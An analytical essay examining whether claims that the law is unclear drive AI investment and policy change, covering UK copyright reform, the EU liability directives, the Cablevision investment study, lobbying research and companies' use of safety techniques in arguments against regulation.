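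Witnesses disagreed about how copyright compares with other obstacles to AI investment. Antony Walker of techUK told the Lords committee that it was "of pretty equal relevance" to energy prices and access to capital. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre saw little evidence that copyright was the main reason AI companies put key operations elsewhere. In a government survey of the AI sector, companies mentioned a lack of regulatory clarity, which is close to legal uncertainty, less often as a barrier than finance or talent. This supports the Centre's view, although it does not show that clarity is unimportant.

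### European companies and liability

The European Commission relied on a 2020 survey when it proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. The polling company Ipsos and researchers at the Université libre de Bruxelles ran the survey for the Commission, and its results appear in *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence* (Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues, 2020). The Commission's impact assessment cites it as showing that liability ranked among the top three barriers to using AI. Of the companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43 per cent named liability, more than named any other external obstacle.

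This survey is more credible than the CCIA poll because its sample was representative and covered ordinary companies. But the 43 per cent applies only to companies that were already planning to adopt AI, and "external" obstacles presumably exclude internal ones such as a shortage of skilled staff.

The larger problem is that a company can worry about liability even when the law is clear. A manufacturer that knows it will have to pay for every accident may hesitate for that reason. The Commission's proposal would have made it easier for injured people to sue, so it would have increased that worry even if it had reduced uncertainty. The survey cannot support the directive without evidence of whether the companies were worried about unclear law or about liability itself.

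The Commission also asked businesses in its public consultation whether victims might struggle to trace harm done by a highly autonomous system to somebody responsible. Of the 85 that answered, 30 agreed and 38 disagreed. These companies had reason to deny legal doubt because the remedy would have exposed them to more claims, unlike the British developers, who had reason to emphasise it because they wanted an exception. The Commission accepted that it could not quantify the scale of the problem.

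### Investment after the Cablevision ruling

In one American case, researchers can observe what investors did, which is usually better evidence than what they say they would do. In 2006 the television company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would store programmes on the company's servers instead of in customers' homes. Film and television companies sued for copyright infringement and won in March 2007, but in August 2008 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, reversed the decision.

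The ruling mattered to the new cloud computing industry, whose customers also stored copyrighted files on a provider's computers. Investors had reason to worry, because record companies had sued the backers of the file-sharing service Napster, and those backers settled for an estimated nine-figure sum.

Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, studied venture capital investment in 243 cloud businesses. They measured how cloud computing's share of technology investment changed in the United States after the ruling, then subtracted the change in the EU, where the ruling did not apply. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both places. CCIA paid for part of this study too, alongside Harvard Business School.

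American investment in these companies rose from an average of $131.0m a quarter before the ruling to $184.7m after it. In the EU it rose from $7.0m to $8.9m. Lerner and Rafert estimated that the ruling, together with French and German decisions that went the other way, added between $728m and $1.3bn to American investment over two and a half years. Even the lower figure exceeds the observed increase of about $540m. The estimate could still be right, because the financial crisis worsened sharply a month after the ruling and investment might otherwise have fallen. But because it exceeds the observed increase, it depends heavily on the comparison with a very small European industry.

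Some of the study's other checks support the conclusion. Investment in internet companies as a whole did not rise in the same way. The effect was clear for companies that rent out storage and computing power, but not for those that sell finished software and rarely hold customers' copyrighted files. It was also stronger in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding. Of the studies here, this one gives the best evidence that copyright law affects technology investment.

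CCIA cited Lerner's original version of the study as evidence that "more legal certainty about liability" can lead to more investment. Lerner and Rafert instead describe the ruling as a transfer of rights from copyright owners to technology firms, and their share-price data fit this reading better. When Cablevision lost in 2007, the shares of listed cloud companies fell by only about half a per cent, which was probably chance. The decision matched earlier cases, so investors learned little from it. When Cablevision won in 2008, the shares rose by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent in two days. Investors seem to have expected the law to go against these companies, so the ruling gave the companies a more favourable rule as well as reducing uncertainty.

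Europe Economics used the same study to check its British estimate. It divided the American effect by two and a half years and scaled it to the size of the British economy, which gave $35m to $62m a year. It then multiplied this by 8.2 to allow for the growth of venture capital since 2011, and by five, assuming that venture capital makes up a fifth of total investment. The result, $1.4bn to $2.5bn, is close to the $1.1bn to $2.4bn from the poll. But the last two steps multiply the figure by 41, and the consultants gave no source for the one-fifth share. They said the comparison was rough and claimed only that it showed the right order of magnitude.

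### Does certainty attract investment by itself?

To separate the two effects, researchers need a case in which the law became clearer and stricter at the same time. If investment then rose, companies would appear to value certainty for its own sake. The surveys and the Europe Economics estimate contain no such case, but Lerner and Rafert's study has one. In November 2008 a Paris court ruled against Wizzgo, a French online video recorder, which made the law clear but unfavorable to technology companies. Similar French services soon closed.

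Lerner and Rafert found that French cloud companies attracted about $16m less in the two years after the ruling than if they had kept up with the rest of the EU. That suggests that certainty alone does not attract investors. However, French cloud companies in the sample had received no venture capital in the three years before the ruling, and received about $0.45m a quarter after it. Investment rose, but more slowly than elsewhere, and a single deal could have changed the result.

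The German figures are even weaker evidence, because German companies received no investment in the two and a half years before the first ruling or in the two and a half years after it. German courts also disagreed with one another for years, so the law there became stricter without becoming clear.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that a permissive rule matters more than a clear one. The UK government's assessment cites research finding that technology and hardware firms spend 5.25 per cent more on research and development in countries with fair use than in those with more restrictive copyright. Fair use is one of the least predictable copyright rules, so legal certainty is unlikely to explain the difference. But the United States also has more capital and a larger market than any other country with fair use, and this kind of research cannot fully separate the effects of those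 advantages from the effects of copyright.

Researchers disagree on which countries have a permissive rule. Europe Economics counted the EU among the places with protection for commercial text and data mining. According to Sinclair, a study by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, compared the United States with Britain and the EU, which it treated as more restrictive. If the EU's exception has not brought it American levels of investment, a British copy might not bring them to Britain either. Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation*, which CCIA Europe and Google commissioned, puts a value on the EU's exception, but the sponsors have an interest in keeping it.

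British officials in effect compared two clear rules, a broad exception and a requirement to license everything, either of which would settle much of the law. They thought the exception could attract developers and the licensing requirement could drive some away, although the licensing option also included disclosure duties and rules for models trained abroad. They also wrote that certainty "typically boosts investment" and that companies that stayed under the stricter rule would find it easier to plan. On their account, certainty has some value, but the content of the rule matters more.

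In its reply to the Lords committee, the industry body techUK (2026) asked for "more clarity around how to incentivise text and data mining". A clear licensing requirement would not provide that kind of clarity.

The government is collecting more evidence, including through a new study of the AI sector that will cover how copyright affects developers. If the study asks each company what it would do under a clear licensing requirement and under a clear exception, ministers could estimate how much of the industry's complaint is about legal uncertainty.

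## Do claims about unclear law change the rules?

British ministers and European officials have both opened proposals by saying that legal uncertainty was holding AI back, although there was little evidence for this. The claim may have helped put their proposals on the agenda, but political scientists who study lobbying have found reasons to doubt that it affects the final law.

### Framing and the status quo

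Calling a law unclear is a way of framing a dispute, or drawing attention to one aspect of it so that people judge the whole differently. Framing works in the laboratory. Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Washington*, describe an experiment in which people chose between treatments for lung cancer. One group read that 68 out of 100 surgery patients and 77 out of 100 radiation patients were alive after a year. Another group read that 32 of the surgery patients and 23 of the radiation patients had died. The odds were the same, but many more people in the second group chose radiation.

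Legislators, unlike people in an experiment, hear from both sides. To find out how often lobbyists change the terms of a real debate, researchers took a random sample of interest groups in Washington and asked a lobbyist from each about the last issue he or she had worked on. They conducted 315 interviews on the resulting 98 issues, and spoke to one participant per issue again 18 to 24 months later. The terms of debate had changed on only four issues, and on three of those only partly. The one complete change concerned an old tax on telephone bills, which phone companies wanted Congress to abolish. As the economy weakened, legislators came to see the tax mainly as $5bn a year that they could not spare.

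Berry and colleagues think such changes are rare because opponents fight back, and because lobbyists have already invested in their arguments and agreed them with allies. But most of the issues they studied were well advanced when the interviews began, so they could not examine how anyone had first framed them. British and European officials used the claim about uncertainty at that first stage. The study suggests that a developer will struggle to turn a debate about artists' pay into one about legal certainty, but it doesn't show how much ministers gain by starting the debate on legal certainty.

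*Lobbying and Policy Change*, a book reviewed by the Cato Institute, followed the same 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. Policy had not changed on 68 of them after two years, or on 58 after four. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure, partly because rich and poor groups often fought on the same side, according to the publisher's summary in Chicago Reference. The president mattered more than resources. When the administration defended existing policy, the estimated chance of change within two years fell from 24 per cent to 6 per cent.

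Defenders of the status quo did well by arguing that change would have uncertain results, since politicians fear losses more than they value gains. Uncertainty can therefore help either side. Supporters of a new statute stress doubt about the current law, while its opponents stress doubt about what the statute would do. The British government used the first argument in 2024 and something close to the second in 2026. The industry bodies that opposed the EU's AI Liability Directive also used the second.

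The status quo looks weaker in the EU. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) covers what 1,043 companies, associations and campaign groups wanted on 112 disputed issues in 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Businesses mostly defended existing policy and were less successful than citizen groups, especially on issues with a lot of conflict.

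The two results conflict less than they seem to. The American sample includes problems that lobbyists only hoped Congress would notice one day. The European sample covers only proposals the Commission has already published, and the Commission tries to propose only what governments and the European Parliament are likely to accept. Dür and colleagues also note that they measured success, not influence, because a group may get what it wants by luck.

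A second European study, by De Bruycker, examined framing directly in 125 EU legislative cases from the same years. Appearing in the news did not make lobbyists significantly more successful, but presenting their goals as good for citizens or consumers did, even for corporate lobbyists. About 19 per cent of groups managed to present their goals this way. The results were similar whether he measured success by interviewing lobbyists or Commission officials. But a group whose goal really is popular will find it easier both to make this claim and to win, so the framing may explain less of the success than the results suggest.

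Media coverage and allies also affect whether lobbying succeeds. Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, found that wealthy groups have more influence on EU policy, except on issues the media cover heavily. Junk and Rasmussen (2018), in *Framing and lobbying success*, studied five European countries and found that framing works only when allies do it together.

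British developers had none of these advantages. Doubt about the law sounds like a company's problem, even when ministers connect it to economic growth. The developers' opponents had a simpler story. Anna Ganley runs the Society of Authors, a trade union for 12,500 writers, illustrators and translators. She told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that AI training was a modern tale of Robin Hood in which rich technology companies did the stealing. Elton John and Paul McCartney got newspapers to cover the subject. The creative industries were almost unanimous, while the developers disagreed about whether they wanted an opt-out.

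### Five disputes compared

| Dispute | Who called the law unclear | Who called it clear | Remedy sought | Result by December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK copyright | Ministers and AI developers | Copyright owners | Exception with an opt-out | Ministers dropped their preference and left the law on training alone | 15 months from the consultation |
| Australian copyright | Not the main argument | Not the main argument | Data mining exception | Government ruled it out, then reportedly planned one | 2 months to refuse, a year to reconsider |
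| EU liability | European Commission | Technology trade associations | Easier proof for victims | Commission withdrew the proposal | 3 years |
| EU data protection | Meta and other companies, then the Commission | The privacy group noyb, which read the law as forbidding Meta's plan | Approval from regulators, then a new GDPR clause | Regulators accepted training on conditions; the clause is before Parliament | 15 weeks for the regulators, over a year so far for the clause |
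| US fair use | The White House, which acknowledged a dispute in March 2026 | Developers and copyright owners, in opposite directions | Favourable court rulings | One appeal ruling, on AI that was not generative | Over 6 years |

No legislature has yet passed the remedy in the fourth column. This is weaker evidence than it seems that claims about unclear law don't change the rules, because most lobbying fails. If five unrelated campaigns each had the odds of success that the American team found after two years, all five would fail about one time in six. These disputes are also well known and not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

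The companies that complained about data protection law gained the most, because the law really was unclear and regulators could clarify much of it without a new statute. In Britain, by contrast, ministers proposed to resolve doubt about copyright law by adding an exception, and copyright owners correctly saw that this would also reduce their rights.

### What else could explain the results

The European Commission's 2022 package on liability comes closest to an experiment on this question. The Commission argued for both proposals in the package partly by saying that old rules left people unsure who was liable for harm from new technology. The Product Liability Directive passed in 2024, while the AI Liability Directive failed. The Commission made this argument for both, so it cannot explain the difference. Industry opposition explains only part of it, since trade associations had also wanted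 very few changes to product liability.

The Product Liability Directive required less change from governments because it updated an EU law they had applied since the 1980s, while the other proposal would have changed how judges in 27 countries handle claims based on fault. The proposals also differed in timing. Governments had agreed the product rules before the American vice-president attacked European regulation in February 2025, so trade pressure could affect only the other proposal. American pressure may have added to governments' existing reluctance, but we cannot separate the two effects from this case.

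The British case makes these explanations easier to tell apart. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all wanted a copyright exception, so American commercial pressure would have pushed ministers towards one, but they moved away from it. Organised opposition is the more likely explanation. The Law Gazette reports that the government abandoned its proposal after "intense scrutiny" from the creative industries. According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), the industries' rejection of the opt-out also led Parliament to require the report in which ministers backed away from the proposal.

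Ministers also had few allies. The UK government noted that some people in the AI and research sectors opposed the opt-out because it would still leave Britain with stricter rules than its competitors. Advocates of change also worked against one another on 22 of the 98 American issues.

A change of government explains little in Britain, where Conservative and Labour ministers each proposed an exception and then retreated. A change of minister might have mattered more. Liz Kendall, who became technology secretary in September 2025, told the Lords committee that the government was having a "reset moment". An election cannot explain Australia's reversal either, because none took place between October 2025, when the government ruled out an exception, and the leak of its plan to introduce one. The clearest effect of a change of government, which the table does not include, was that American agencies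 abandoned most of their 2023 joint statement on biased software although the statutes stayed the same.

EU governments reworded one proposal's rules on coded personal data to bring them back towards what the Court of Justice had decided. No British court had ruled on AI training, so rulings cannot explain the British retreat, although ministers did cite the growing number of American lawsuits as a reason to wait.

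Delay is harder to use as an explanation, because the delay itself must have a cause. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* notes that British ministers have not explicitly ruled out a broader copyright exception. Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* says the latest King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned bills, contained no AI legislation. Some delay was deliberate, and not only technology companies wanted it. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre told the Lords committee that hasty reform carried a "real risk" of unintended consequences.

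A stalled proposal may still succeed. Of the 68 American issues on which nothing had happened after two years, there was significant change on ten in the next two. The Australian plan may also succeed later.

The cases suggest that claims about unclear law better explain why a proposal is made than whether it passes. In Britain and the EU, the outcome depended mainly on what the governments with the power to change the law were willing to do, and organised opponents could change what those governments would accept.

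### Whether talk of uncertainty creates it

A proposal to change the law can affect how companies behave while it is under discussion, even if it later fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can buy a licence to a publisher's archive for £1m now, or wait a year and lose £300,000 in sales. If it sees a 40 per cent chance that Parliament will have made the licence unnecessary by then, it will wait, because the expected saving on the licence is £400,000. If it sees a 20 per cent chance, it will buy now, because the expected saving is only £200,000. An announcement that ministers prefer a copyright exception could raise the developer's estimate enough to delay the deal, without any change in the law.

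The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thinks something like this happened. It wrote that mixed messages and a long consultation had "undermined trust and stalled licensing and investment". Ganley's evidence supports this view. She said that publishing already had very good licensing arrangements and that copyright law needed no changes. She also complained that the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan before the consultation closed, which made her suspect that ministers had already decided the outcome. A developer who shared her suspicion would have expected a copyright exception and had less reason to pay for licences.

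Other evidence suggests that the licensing market kept growing. In March 2026 the British government reported that it "continues to grow", and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee itself described a market that was already emerging. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, repeated the point in May in *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

Both accounts could be right, because a market can grow and still grow more slowly than it otherwise would have. The government was also describing the wider market, in which American companies sign many of the deals. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* describes the British market as being at an early stage, so a few postponed contracts would make a large difference there.

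CREATe found a global move towards licensing, whatever Britain decides, and attributed it to developers' need for good data and to legal uncertainty in the major jurisdictions. On this account, legal uncertainty encourages licensing, which is the opposite of what the Lords committee found.

The disagreement probably comes from two kinds of doubt, one about whether the law will change and one about what it already requires. A developer that expects Parliament to permit unlicensed training has a reason to wait, while a developer that might lose a lawsuit under existing law has a reason to buy a licence. The British consultation mostly added to doubt about future law, and American lawsuits create doubt about existing law. Large developers train their main models abroad, so the lawsuits should matter more to them. The consultation should matter more to British companies that fine-tune models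 at home.

Researchers could test this by counting licences for use in Britain before and after December 2024, when the consultation opened, and again after March 2026, when ministers retreated. If the Lords committee is right, the number should have fallen and then recovered relative to American deals. But the government says companies publish little about their deals, so nobody outside the industry can do the count.

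More deals might not help the people Ganley represents. CREATe also found that licensing money does not reach authors and performers through royalties in any transparent way. Ganley told the committee that the median author earned £7,000 from book sales. If a publisher signed a profitable licence and its authors noticed no difference, they might reasonably conclude that the market had stalled.

Ministers can reduce this kind of doubt as well as cause it. The committee asked them to state that commercial developers in Britain should obtain licences. The statement would not have bound a judge, but it would have given developers notice not to count on an exception. A promise to make no change for five years would have had a similar effect. A government that wants to keep all its options open cannot make either commitment, so the flexibility that ministers chose in March 2026 leaves some doubt.

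### Safety techniques as arguments against regulation

Companies can also argue that the science is unsettled, or change what they do so that a rule no longer covers it. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how AI companies use techniques that the companies present as protecting safety or privacy. Yew and Judge borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing networks. A company can avoid a rule by doing nearly the same thing in a form the rule does not cover, or it can try to change the rule.

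Their examples of avoidance mostly concern personal data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard made a deal that let Google learn whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop. The companies encrypted the records before matching them, and Google said neither side could see the other's identifiable information. Privacy laws generally apply only to identifiable data, so the encryption could support an argument that those laws did not apply. The data on customers' purchases still helped Google sell advertisements.

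In federated learning, a company sends the model to people's phones, which train it on their messages and return only the adjustments. The messages stay on the phones, so the company has a reason to say that it never held the data. In 2021 Google told the EU that privacy techniques like this one would make it difficult to meet some of the draft AI Act's requirements on datasets, or to give officials direct access to the data. If lawmakers had accepted this argument in full, a company could have avoided inspection by choosing a technique that protects privacy.

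The arguments for changing rules resemble claims about unclear law more closely. In 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models, which the governor later vetoed. Anthropic argued that the science of testing models was so new that lawmakers had reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told American officials in 2023 that methods for measuring risk were still immature and that governments should help develop them.

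These statements were probably true, but they were also useful to the companies, which had written their own safety policies and could offer them in place of legal duties. Yew and Judge think that testing presented as rigorous science makes self-regulation look more legitimate and makes the companies look like the technical authorities. They do not argue that the techniques fail to protect people. Encryption, for example, can keep a shopper's records safe from thieves and also help a company stay outside privacy law.

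Their evidence is mostly about what companies asked for, and it is harder to tell whether the requests changed the law. Google wanted the AI Act to exclude open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and the final Act does exempt much of it. But the exemption does not cover high-risk systems, and universities and volunteer programmers who release free models had their own reasons to want it. The EU also required developers of the most advanced models to test for systemic risks, despite the argument that the science was immature. That argument may have affected how the duty was written, since legislators left the details to a code of practice that the developers helped to shape.

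The remedy a company proposes is again a useful guide to its motives. If testing methods are too immature for detailed rules, the remedy is to improve the methods and set a date for reconsidering the rules. OpenAI's request for government help with testing fits the first of these steps. A company that offers only voluntary commitments, with no date for replacing them, would benefit if testing methods stayed immature.
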